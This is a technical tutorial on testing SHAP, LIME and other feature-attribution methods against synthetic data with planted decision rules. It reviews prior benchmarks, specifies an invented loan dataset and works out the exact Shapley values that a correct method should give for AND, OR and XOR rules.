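# Testing explanation methods on synthetic data with known decision rules

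## What a planted-rule test measures

A planted-rule test checks methods that explain machine-learning models. The tester writes a decision rule, generates artificial data whose labels follow that rule, trains a model on the data and applies an explanation method to the model. The tester can then compare the explanation with the known rule, whereas real data usually provides no known answer for comparison.

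The methods under test produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a trained model's output made by a separate method after training. People want them because many accurate models, such as deep neural networks, are too complicated to read directly. For example, in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of posts outside its training data. The explanation listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism class.

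That explanation is convincing because the words are odd and a count in the training data backs it up. If it had listed "church" and "scripture", most readers would probably have accepted it, whether or not the classifier relied on those words. Nobody had an independent record of what the classifier did, so readers could not have told a true explanation from one that was only plausible.

Explanation methods often disagree, so comparing them does not show which one is correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Researchers have also devised scores that need no reference answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and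 Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 evaluation metrics, and several studies that found many of the common ones unreliable. The paper attributes this unreliability largely to the lack of an external reference, which a planted rule supplies.

### The loan example

The example throughout is an invented bank that refuses a loan application when the amount is high (H) and documents are missing (D). Each condition holds in half the applications, independently of the other, so the bank refuses a quarter of them. "Refuse when H and D" is the planted rule, which is the rule the tester writes to assign the labels in a synthetic dataset.

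The data also contain three features that the rule does not use. The channel (C) through which the application arrived is a distractor, a feature outside the rule that carries no information about the label. A phone call (E) agrees with D in 90% of cases, meaning there is a call when documents are missing and none when they are complete. E is therefore a stand-in feature, one outside the rule that correlates with a feature inside it. The bank sends a refusal letter (L) only after a refusal.

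| Case | Amount high (H) | Documents missing (D) | Channel (C) | Phone call (E) | Refusal letter (L) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | online | yes | yes | refused |
| 2 | yes | no | branch | no | no | granted |
| 3 | no | yes | branch | yes | no | granted |
| 4 | no | no | online | no | no | granted |
| 5 | yes | no | online | yes | no | granted |

Case 5 is one of the minority in which the call and the documents disagree.

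The features also become known at different points in the case. The bank knows the amount at the start, the call is event 2, and at event 4 the bank records whether documents are missing. An event log is a set of recorded cases, a trace is the ordered events of one case, and a prefix of length *m* is the first *m* events of a trace. A prefix of length 3 therefore contains H and E but not D. Loan applications are common in research on process prediction, which forecasts how an unfinished case will end. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) draws on a widely used log from a Dutch financial institution, and *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) uses a simulator of a fictional loan process.

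### Attributions, SHAP and LIME

Most planted-rule tests concern attributions, which are scores for how much each input feature contributed to an output. The obvious way to get a feature's score is to remove the feature and see how the output changes, but a trained model normally needs a value for every feature. The baseline is the set of values, or the sample of background data, that replaces a feature treated as absent. Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the population mean and draws from the training data among the usual choices, and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind.

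Taking features away one at a time has a flaw, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate with the expression "1 OR 1". Hide the first value and the result is still 1. Hide the second instead and it is still 1. By this reckoning neither value matters, which is absurd. Their remedy is to look at every subset of the features, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game:

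φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature *i*, *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when the features in S have their actual values and the baseline fills in the rest. The difference on the right is the change in output when *i* joins S. The fraction weights this change by the probability that, if the features are revealed one by one in random order, those revealed before *i* are exactly the ones in S. With two features, both weights are 1/2. With three, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two single features and 1/3 for the pair.

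If a model follows the bank's rule exactly and outputs 1 for a refusal, its expected output is 0.25 before any inputs are revealed. Revealing that the amount is high (H) raises this to 0.5, and also revealing that documents are missing (D) raises it to 1. The attributions for a refused application must add up to the total rise of 0.75, which the formula divides equally between H and D because they enter the rule in the same way.

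Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this formula. Its attributions are called SHAP values, and the starting figure, 0.25 above, is called the "base value". Lundberg and Lee showed that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the base value and the scores sum to the model's output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature's contribution grows or stays the same.

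The theorem determines how to divide the credit for a given v, but it doesn't determine v, which depends on how absent features are filled in. There are two main ways to do this. The conditional version draws their values from cases that match the features already revealed, while the marginal version draws them from the background data regardless of what is revealed. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two agree only when the features are mutually independent. The features in the bank's data are not independent. Missing documents are more likely when there was a call, so the conditional version gives the call credit even in a model that ignores calls, while the marginal version gives it none. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations, then offer the assumption that features are independent as a way to simplify the computation, which amounts to using the marginal version.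 Two analyses can therefore report different "SHAP values" for the same prediction.

Computing exact values takes much more computation as features are added, because the number of subsets doubles with each one. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore estimate the values by sampling random orderings. They calculate that, in the worst case, about 65,000 samples per feature keep 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the exact value, regardless of the number of features.

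LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model around one input. It makes many variants of the input by randomly switching off parts of it (words, in the newsgroup case), runs the original model on each variant, and gives more weight to variants closer to the original input. It then fits a linear formula with few terms to the results, and the coefficients are the explanation. The formula is meant to match the model near this input, which is called local fidelity, but not necessarily elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear formula. The bank's rule is a mild case of this, since no weighted sum of H and D reproduces an "and" exactly. The regression does not return Shapley values with LIME's default weighting, but Lundberg and Lee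 found a weighting of the variants with which the same kind of regression does.

### From rule to explanation

In a planted-rule test, the tester chooses a rule, generates data from it, trains a model on the data, and applies an explanation method to the model. The tester then compares the explanation with the rule. A mismatch can arise at any of the four steps.

The error can come from the tester, who may misread the rule and expect the wrong answer. Testers have often read each feature's importance off the planted formula, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that a feature's contribution can vary from case to case when the formula is non-linear. For example, the bank grants every application for a low amount, whether or not documents are missing, so a tester who expects H and D to share the credit equally in every case is wrong before any model is trained.

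The data can be at fault because more than one rule may fit the labels. If the bank sends a letter after every refusal, "refused when there is a letter" fits the labels as well as the planted rule does. If a small sample has no cases like case 5, it can't be used to distinguish a rule based on missing documents from one based on phone calls.

The model may also fail to learn the planted rule. Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a logistic regression on data in which the label depended on whether an odd number of three features equalled 1. Logistic regression cannot represent such a rule, and the explanation showed no feature with significant influence. They also let a support vector machine, another standard classifier, overfit a dataset made only of irrelevant features. The explanation showed that features influenced the model's predictions, although the data held no pattern. Both explanations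 were right about the model even though they disagreed with the rule that generated the data.

Only the last kind of mismatch comes from the explanation method itself, and even then the cause may be the choice of baseline. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained one network on two uncorrelated features and another on correlated ones, using the same formula to generate the labels. The SHAP values seemed to shrink when the features were correlated. When Barr and colleagues kept the correlated model but gave the explainer the uncorrelated data as its baseline, the values looked essentially as they had for the uncorrelated model. The shrinkage therefore came from the change in baseline rather than from a difference in what the network had learned.

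### Two kinds of truth

An explanation can be correct in two senses, a distinction that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also draw. Recovery is agreement between the explanation and the rule-level truth, meaning which features the planted rule uses and how. A faithful explanation matches the model-level truth, meaning which features the trained model uses and how, whether or not the model learned the planted rule.

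Suppose a model trained on the bank's data refuses whenever the amount is high (H) and there was a call (E). It is wrong only when the amount is high and the call disagrees with the documents (D). If such disagreements are equally common for high and low amounts, these cases make up 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%, of the total, so the model is 95% accurate. An explanation that names H and E is faithful to this model but does not recover the planted rule, while one that names H and D recovers the rule but misdescribes the model.

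Which failure matters depends on what the explanation is for. An auditor investigating what the bank's model bases its refusals on needs the model-level truth, because an explanation that named missing documents would hide the model's reliance on phone calls. Someone who uses a model only to learn about the world needs the rule-level truth.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested this with one experiment of each sort. In the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default from a lending site's records. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another, and measured how the predicted risk changed. Resetting features in the order given by the marginal version lowered the risk far more than using the conditional version's order. This is because the conditional version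 spreads credit to correlated features that the model may barely use, and changing those has little effect on the prediction. In a separate model of mortality, the conditional version gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model.

In their other experiment, a planted-rule test, Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and defined a simulated drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. At each position in the ranking, the conditional version had found more of the 40 genes than the marginal version. It spreads credit to features outside the model, which was a fault in the loan setting but helped here because a gene that the lasso had dropped could still be one of the 40.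 When they replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated features, the marginal version also recovered more genes than it had with the lasso. A recovery score therefore depends on the model as well as the explanation method, so it doesn't measure the method alone.

The tester knows the rule-level truth for certain, but it can stand in for the model-level truth only to the extent that the model has learned the rule. Testers therefore check the model first, or write it by hand instead of training it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead measure the model-level truth directly, by changing one feature and recording how much the trained model's output changes. This works even when the model is poor, but it requires choosing how to change the feature. For tabular data, they lower it by one small step, which is close to computing a gradient, so I expect the resulting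 reference to favour gradient-based methods.

### Early tests

Researchers were already using artificial data with known relevant features to test feature selection, a practice Barr and colleagues trace to a 2003 benchmark. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 experiments included eight synthetic datasets designed to test explanation methods, some of which date back to work from 2008 and 2009.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues count a 2013 article by Paulo Cortez and Mark Embrechts, *Using sensitivity analysis and visualization techniques to open black box data mining*, among the first to set out the approach. In a 2011 forerunner, *Opening Black Box Data Mining Models Using Sensitivity Analysis*, Cortez and Embrechts planted two formulas with three inputs. The first input had about 70% of the impact, the second had the rest, and the third had none. Their method, sensitivity analysis, varies inputs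 through their range and records how the model's output changes. Varying one input at a time, with the others fixed at their averages, ranked the inputs well only when the output was a number. Varying all the inputs together also worked for most of the classification tasks. The 2013 article extended the trial to four types of model and ten synthetic datasets.

The tests of 2020 and 2021 examined SHAP and LIME. Barr and colleagues built a generator of tabular data with three kinds of feature: informative ones that enter a written formula for the label, redundant ones that are random mixtures of the informative ones, and nuisance ones that are pure noise. A feature that scores below the nuisance features is suspect. In their simplest trial, the label depended on one of two features, and that feature's SHAP values were about a hundred times larger than the other's. Adding redundant features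 changed the results considerably, even though the formula stayed the same.

In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) also used loans for one of their datasets. It has 54 applications, described by job situation, credit score and debt-to-income ratio, and an application is accepted if an equation gives it a value of at least 32. To get a reference answer in LIME's format, they ran LIME's last step, the local linear fit, on data from the equation, and compared the coefficients with those LIME produced from a trained network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise this design for tying the test to one method and for assuming that LIME's own procedure gives correct explanations. They also criticise Barr and colleagues and Cortez and Embrechts for taking reference answers from the data-generating formula, because these may not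 match what the trained model does.

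## Choosing a rule and generating the data

The early tests mostly used numerical formulas as decision rules. A rule can also be a logical condition, a decision tree or a requirement about the order of events, and each form can reveal different errors in an explanation method.

### The form of the rule

In a weighted sum, each feature adds a fixed number of points to a score, regardless of the other features. If the bank computed a risk score of 2H + D, a high amount would always add 2 points and missing documents would always add 1. This kind of rule tests whether a method gets the direction and relative size of effects right, which most methods do. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) describes an earlier test by Tritscher and colleagues in which most methods found the relevant features perfectly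 for linear formulas but did worse on non-linear ones.

When a threshold turns the score into a decision, the weights are a poor guide to what matters. Suppose the bank refuses when 2H + D reaches a certain value. If that value is 3, both conditions are necessary, which is the planted rule. If it is 1, either condition is enough. If it is 2, the bank refuses every high amount and nothing else, so the documents have no effect on any decision even though they have a weight in the formula. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues plant a threshold rule on three features with values between 0 and 1. A case is positive if 0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) exceeds 0.6. The last two terms add up to at most 0.375, so no case is positive unless the first feature contributes as well.

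Logical rules test how a method handles features that matter only in combination, as H and D do under the bank's AND rule. Under an OR rule, either condition is enough, and researchers disagree about what a correct explanation should be when both hold. Tritscher and colleagues count a value as relevant if changing it would change the result of its part of the formula, so in "true OR true" neither value counts. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue that both count. They give each value a score of 1/(k + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other values that must change before this one becomes decisive, so each gets 1/2. A tester who plants an OR rule has to choose a definition beforehand, or a method's low score may only reflect a difference in definitions.

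XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. If each condition holds in half the cases, independently, then knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the label. Explanation methods that examine features one at a time or fit a linear formula therefore fail on XOR. The model being explained can also fail to learn it. In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the planted rule rounds the first two of ten random numbers to 0 or 1 and applies XOR to them. A neural network trained on this dataset of 1,000 cases was 96.6% accurate, but C5.0, a decision-tree learner, found no rule.

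Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues generated random formulas with three to ten variables. Some were non-monotonic, meaning that switching an input on can change the result in either direction, depending on the other inputs. KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values by regression, identified the right features in these formulas less than 4% of the time. A different estimator of Shapley values did so between 15% and 40% of the time. Since both methods estimate the same kind of quantity, much of KernelSHAP's failure probably came from the estimation or its settings rather than from Shapley values themselves.

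A decision tree applies different conditions in different regions of the data, so it can test whether a method that claims to explain single cases does so. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple rule of this type. With *d* features, the weights are 0, 1, 2, …, *d* − 1 if the feature values sum to a positive number, and the reverse otherwise. The feature with the largest weight in one region has a weight of zero in the other, so a method that reports an average over all the data is wrong in both.

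In an event log, a rule can also depend on the order of events. If the bank refused applications in which the document check came after the credit check, refused and granted cases could contain the same events. An explanation that scores each type of event regardless of position could not express that rule.

A rule can also depend on something being absent. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) added watermarks and other artefacts to photographs of birds and found that explanation methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The bank's rule also depends on an absence, but the log records missing documents as an explicit value, which makes the method's task easier.

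### Distractors and stand-in features

Distractors test whether a method credits irrelevant features. The test is harder if a distractor resembles a relevant feature. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article in one half of each review to "a" or "the" according to its label. In the other half, they changed all the articles to one word chosen at random. The classifiers were over 97% accurate, so they must have used the informative articles. Zhou and colleagues then examined the attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the text and which some researchers treat as attributions. In one model, attention fell only on the informative articles, but this pattern did not persist when they retrained the model ten times.

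Stand-in features make it uncertain which features the model uses, as with the model that relies on phone calls instead of documents.

The tester can avoid this by making all features independent, but features in real data are often correlated, and this may cause a method to fail. Liu and colleagues instead let the tester set the correlation. They compared each feature's attribution with the change in the model's output when only that feature was replaced by its expected value. LIME's score on this measure fell by as much as 90% as the correlation approached 1.

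### Noise, balance, size and seeds

Real labels contain errors and inconsistent judgements. Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, simulate two kinds of noise. One blurs the thresholds in a rule, as when loan officers disagree about how much debt is "high". The other occasionally shifts a value to a neighbouring category, as when an officer misreads a form. A simpler option is to flip a fixed share of labels at random, which also limits the accuracy a model can reach. If the tester flips 5% of the bank's labels, the planted rule is 95% accurate. A model that refuses when the amount is high and there was a call is also 95% accurate on clean labels, so the tester needs to know the noise rate to interpret a model's accuracy.

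The planted rule also determines the class balance. The bank refuses 25% of applications, so a model that grants every application is 75% accurate. The better way to equalize the classes is to make each condition hold in about 71% of applications, which keeps H and D independent. Discarding granted applications until the classes are equal would make H and D dependent, because both conditions would hold in 50% of the remaining applications, whereas independence would imply only 44%.

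Published datasets range from 1,000 cases to the roughly 4 million that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues generated for their three-feature rule. The dataset size a test needs depends largely on the rarest cases that distinguish the planted rule from alternative rules. For the loan data, these are the high-amount applications in which the call and the documents conflict. A dataset of 10,000 applications contains about 500 of them, but a dataset of 100 contains only about 5.

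The data should also include inputs like those an explanation method creates. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues base their image tests on a dataset of artificial birds in which some training images lack a beak, a wing or another part. The model has therefore been trained on incomplete birds before the tester removes a part to see how much it matters.

Random seeds, the numbers that initialise a random number generator, make a test repeatable. The data, the model's training and the explanation method should each have a separate seed, so that the tester can vary one while holding the others fixed. The beer reviews show that one run is not enough. Liu and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of ten trials and include a method that assigns random attributions, which shows what score a method can get by chance.

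### Generators for tables and time series

XAI-Bench, the library of Liu and colleagues, generates tables whose features follow a known probability distribution. The analyst can therefore use a formula to calculate the expected values needed for the conditional version of SHAP. With real data, the analyst has to approximate them, because there may be few or no cases that match the feature values already known. Suppose two features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Once the first has the value *x*, the second has mean ρ*x* and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ is 0.5 and *x* is 2, the second has mean 1 and variance 0.75.

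The tester can draw features from normal distributions or mixtures of them, or use categorical features, and can set the correlations between features. The labels can come from a weighted sum, step functions, curves or the two-region rule described above. Exact Shapley values still take a lot of computation when there are many features.

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, object that a model trained on such data may rely on stand-in features instead of the planted rule. Their generator, part of the OpenXAI library, creates well-separated clusters in which the features are independent. Each cluster has a list of the features that affect its labels, with a weight for each. The standard dataset has 5,000 cases, 20 features and balanced classes. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on data of this kind follows the planted explanation.

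The guarantee is less useful if models are inaccurate. In *T-Explainer* (2024), two models trained on 1,000 cases from this generator, with 20 features, reached only 83.5% accuracy. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example with four Gaussian clusters in which the stated importance scores do not match the boundary the model learned. One possible reason is that a model must identify a case's cluster before it can apply the right weights, and it can do so using any feature, including those the cluster's own rule does not use.

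For time series, *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) adds a short pattern to a background signal and records its position. The tester chooses the background (such as noise, a random walk or a seasonal cycle), the pattern, its strength and length, and whether its position varies. In Baer's example, each series has 100 time steps. Each series in one class contains a single pulse, and each series in the other contains a burst of oscillation. Both patterns last 30 steps and appear at a random position. A correct explanation should concentrate on those 30 steps.

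Baer warns that the generator may introduce other differences between the classes, which a model can use instead of the intended pattern. For example, if the tester standardises each series after adding the pattern, a pulse and an oscillation may shift the background by different amounts, so that the class affects values outside the recorded window.

### Process simulators

De Moor, Weytjens and colleagues (2025) built SimBank, a simulator of loan applications at a fictional bank, to compare methods that recommend actions during a case, such as which interest rate to offer. The simulated process includes activities that repeat or run in parallel. A 2026 study of process predictions used SimBank to test explanations. The tester can rewrite the bank's policy, add activities, and choose what share of past decisions followed the policy rather than chance. With a fixed seed, the simulator can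 replay a case with a different action and give the true outcome of that action, which no real log contains.

In SimBank, the client's actual quality affects the bank's profit, but the bank sees only an estimate of it. A model trained on the bank's data is not given the actual quality, so the tester in a planted-rule test should not expect an explanation of the model to include it.

Other tools add rules to a process model that the tester supplies. In *Generating Decision-Aware Models & Logs*, Jouck, de Leoni and Depaire start with a table in which every combination of inputs can lead to every outcome, then delete entries at random. They keep at least one entry for each combination, so every case can continue, and at least one for each outcome, so every branch of the process remains possible. In their example, a choice among three levels of inspection depends on two yes-or-no inputs. The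 table starts with 12 entries and can shrink to 4, where the inputs fully determine the outcome. Stopping earlier leaves some randomness in the decisions.

*CauseCheck* (Hake, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that plants the causes of departures from a standard process. The tester sets the probability that an activity is inserted, skipped, repeated, replaced or swapped when an attribute has a particular value. In one loan log of 1,000 cases, half the cases belonged to Bank A, and each of those had a 50% chance of skipping the first activity. The expected number of skips was 250, and the log contained 233. The tool can also add departures that have no cause. Sommers, Sidorova and van Dongen (2025), in *A Ground Truth Approach for Assessing Process Mining Techniques*, criticise generators that inject noise directly into a finished log, because they miss many typical deviations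 and break the link between the log and the model that produced it.

*Synthetic event log with control-flow deviations and known ground-truth causal factors* (Coralage, Armas Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) is a ready-made alternative. The University of Melbourne's repository provides it with the normative process model. The log also describes a loan process, and its third version dates from 26 November 2025. Like CauseCheck's logs, it suits tests of whether a method can find the cause of a deviation, rather than the reason for a refusal.

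### Realism and known truth

Semi-synthetic data keep real features and replace the labels. Hind and colleagues did this with the credit records of about 10,000 applicants. An algorithm learned a short rule for predicting repayment, and they rounded its thresholds to make it look more like a loan officer's. The rule approves applicants with moderate debt, accounts averaging more than four years old, few past delinquencies and none in the last year. It also approves anyone with low debt and no credit inquiries in the last two years. The rule predicts actual repayment with 71% accuracy, but because it generated the new labels, it matches them perfectly.

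The features keep their real correlations, which makes the test more realistic, but some features may act as stand-ins for those in the rule without the tester knowing. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier test on pictures of dogs and birds. Its designers matched the backgrounds perfectly to the labels and expected explanations to highlight only the background, but a model could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone.

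Their own procedure prevents this by making the original features less predictive. They keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, then plant an artefact that matches the new labels. A model that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. At *r* = 0.5, the original features don't help predict the label, so a model that is nearly always right must be using the artefact. In their image tests, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen in the altered region, which covered 40% of the image. SHAP did best of the five methods they tested on images, but on average it placed only 69% of its attribution there.

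It is hard to check directly whether such results carry over to real data, but Liu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. They made a synthetic copy of a wine-quality dataset by drawing features with the same correlations and taking each label from the most similar real wines. They then trained models on the copy and on the original, and found that the explanations of the models' predictions for the same real wines were similar. This suggests that the copy is a reasonable substitute, though both sets of explanations could be wrong.

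Their rankings of explanation methods were similar but not identical across synthetic datasets. On a fully artificial dataset, SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed for correlated features, came closest to the exact Shapley values, followed by SHAP, LIME and MAPLE, another local method. The order was the same on the copy of the wine dataset, even though the model was a decision tree instead of a neural network. On a copy of a forest-fire dataset, MAPLE ranked above LIME. Liu and colleagues still expect a gap between synthetic and real data, and recommend human trials on real data after the synthetic tests.

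Results can change much more between types of data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that a method based on the model's gradient scored 0.98 out of 1 on tables but only 0.38 on images. Part of the difference may arise because their reference answer for tables is itself similar to a gradient. They regard synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications. Islam, Weber and colleagues likewise argue in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models* that methods need testing in each application. They built a synthetic copy of flight-delay data for this purpose, but have tried the approach only on that dataset.

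Making data more realistic can also mean giving up the known truth. RealCause, a widely used tool, learns from a log to estimate what would have happened under different decisions. De Moor and colleagues checked its estimates against SimBank's true outcomes. When the log came from random decisions, RealCause ranked the methods correctly. When nearly all decisions followed the bank's policy, as in most real logs, it rated random decisions above a trained model. In SimBank, random decisions actually earned 24% less than the bank's policy, and the trained model earned 5% more.

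A failure on planted data is therefore more informative than a success. If a method misses an artefact that a model certainly uses, there is little reason to trust it to find an unknown one. Success with an obvious artefact proves less, because the method may still miss subtler ones. SHAP, for example, detected watermarks better when they were more visible. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing a real model, in which researchers train models guaranteed to use known features and check that the planned method highlights them.

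### Specification of the loan dataset

Each application is a trace of six events, and event *k* takes place on day *k*, so neither the length of the trace nor its timing carries information. For the yes-or-no variables, 1 means yes.

| Event | Variable | How to generate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Application | Amount high (H) | 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| 1. Application | Channel (C) | "online" with probability 0.5, otherwise "branch" |
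| 2. Contact | Phone call (E) | equal to D with probability 0.9, otherwise 1 − D |
| 3. File opened | none | identical in every case |
| 4. Document check | Documents missing (D) | 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| 5. Decision | Label (Y) | 1 (refused) if H = 1 and D = 1, otherwise 0 (granted) |
| 6. Closing | Refusal letter (L) | equal to Y |

H, C and D are independent of one another. The program must draw D before E because the documents are already missing when the bank decides whether to call, even though the log records D after E. A separate random draw, independent of H and C, determines whether E agrees with D.

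The standard version has 10,000 training cases from seed 1, 10,000 test cases from seed 2, and no label noise. The model receives only H and D unless a test adds other variables. The training data should contain about 2,500 refusals. Each of the four combinations of H and D should have about 2,250 cases in which E agrees with D and 250 in which it does not. A count more than about 130 away from 2,250, or 50 away from 250, suggests a programming error.

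The tester can change one setting at a time. Replacing AND with OR in the decision raises the refusal rate to 75%, and XOR gives 50%. Lowering the agreement between E and D from 0.9 to 0.5 turns the call into a distractor. To add label noise, the tester applies the rule, flips Y with a chosen probability, and then sets L so that the letter still matches the recorded decision. H and D matter equally in the AND rule, so refused cases cannot show whether a method ranks features correctly. To test ranking, the tester can replace the label with the numerical score 2H + D.

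## Working out the attribution a correct method should give

The planted rule uses the amount (H) and the documents (D), but a tester needs to check more than whether an explanation puts those two features at the top. An attribution method returns a signed number for each feature in each case, and the correct numbers depend on the form of the rule, the values of both features and the baseline. The tester should work them out before running the method, because it is easy to justify almost any result afterwards.

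For these calculations, assume that the model reproduces the rule exactly and outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for a grant.

### Exact values for AND, OR and XOR

Two features can be revealed in only two orders, and a feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the expected output over both. For a refused application (H = 1, D = 1), revealing H first raises the expected output from 1/4 to 1/2, and revealing it after D raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. These increases are 1/4 and 1/2, so H's Shapley value is 3/8. By symmetry, D's is also 3/8.

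The bank grants a low amount with missing documents (H = 0, D = 1). If H comes first, the expected output falls from 1/4 to 0, and if H comes after D, it falls from 1/2 to 0, so H gets −3/8. If D comes first, the output rises from 1/4 to 1/2. If D comes after H, nothing changes, because the bank grants every low amount. D therefore gets +1/8. Missing documents get credit towards refusal even though the bank grants the amount, so a tester who expected zero for D would mark a correct method wrong.

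The same steps give the values for the other cases and for the OR and XOR rules. Each cell lists the value for H, then the value for D.

| H | D | AND (base 1/4) | OR (base 3/4) | XOR (base 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3/8, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/8 | −1/4, −1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/8, −3/8 | 3/8, −1/8 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | −3/8, 1/8 | −1/8, 3/8 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/8, −1/8 | −3/8, −3/8 | −1/4, −1/4 |

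When both conditions hold, the AND and OR rules both refuse the application, but each feature gets three times as much attribution under AND as under OR. Under OR, the bank refuses three quarters of all applications, so only 1/4 is left to divide between the features.

Under XOR, revealing one feature leaves the expected output at 1/2, and whichever feature is revealed second produces the whole change. Each feature therefore gets half of that change, which is +1/4 for a refusal and −1/4 for a grant. A high amount counts towards refusal when the documents are complete and against it when they are missing, so its average attribution over all cases with a high amount is zero.

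Analysts often summarise SHAP values over a whole dataset, which can hide the rule. When features are independent, the signed average of a feature's values is zero for any rule, because the rises and falls around the base cancel. Analysts usually avoid this by averaging the absolute values. For the loan data, this gives 1/4 for both H and D under AND, OR and XOR, so a bar chart of these averages looks the same for all three rules. Averaging H's signed values over high amounts only gives +1/4 under AND and OR but zero under XOR. To tell AND from OR, the tester has to look at individual combinations of H and D.

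Adding the channel (C) to the inputs leaves the table unchanged. C never changes the output, whatever order the inputs are added in, so its attribution is zero and the attributions of H and D stay the same.

The calculation is simpler for weighted sums. For a linear model with independent features, Chen and colleagues give a feature's Shapley value as its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. With the numerical score 2H + D, a high amount gets 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1 and missing documents get 1/2, whatever the other feature's value. The amount's attribution is always twice the size of the documents' attribution.

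### The reference and the units

The figure of 3/8 for each feature is the average over four comparisons, each between the refused application and a single other application instead of the whole population. If the other application has a low amount and complete documents, H and D get 1/2 each. If it has a high amount and complete documents, D gets 1 and H gets 0, since both applications have the same amount. If it has a low amount and missing documents, H gets 1 and D gets 0. If it is another refused application, both get 0.

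All of these are correct Shapley values for the same refusal, but they correspond to different questions, such as "why refused rather than granted like that one?" and "why refused, given how the bank usually decides?" According to Sarpong and Commey, Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi catalogue at least four Shapley values for explaining models. The tester therefore needs to give the explainer the background data that the expected answer assumes. If the background consists only of granted applications, for example, the expected value rises from 3/8 to 1/2.

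The correct attribution also depends on the units of the model's output. Some explainers work with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusal to the probability of a grant. If a trained model outputs 99% for applications it would refuse and 1% for the rest, its log-odds are about 4.6 and −4.6, a range of 9.2 instead of 1. Every number in the table is then multiplied by 9.2, so 3/8 becomes about 3.4. The signs and ratios stay the same because this model has only two possible outputs, but with more than two, the ratios can change as well.

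### Features that carry the same information

The marginal and conditional versions of SHAP, which many papers call "interventional" and "observational", agree when features are independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much they can differ when one feature is an exact copy of another.

Suppose the bank's file stores the amount twice, as H and as a copy K, and a simpler model reads only H and refuses every high amount. For a high amount, the expected outputs are:

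| Revealed | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| H | 1 | 1 |
| K | 1/2 | 1 |
| H and K | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when K is revealed alone. The marginal version still draws H from the whole population, so the expected output stays at 1/2. The conditional version draws H from applications with the same K, all of which have high amounts. The marginal version therefore assigns 1/2 to H and 0 to K, while the conditional version assigns 1/4 to each, even though the model never uses K.

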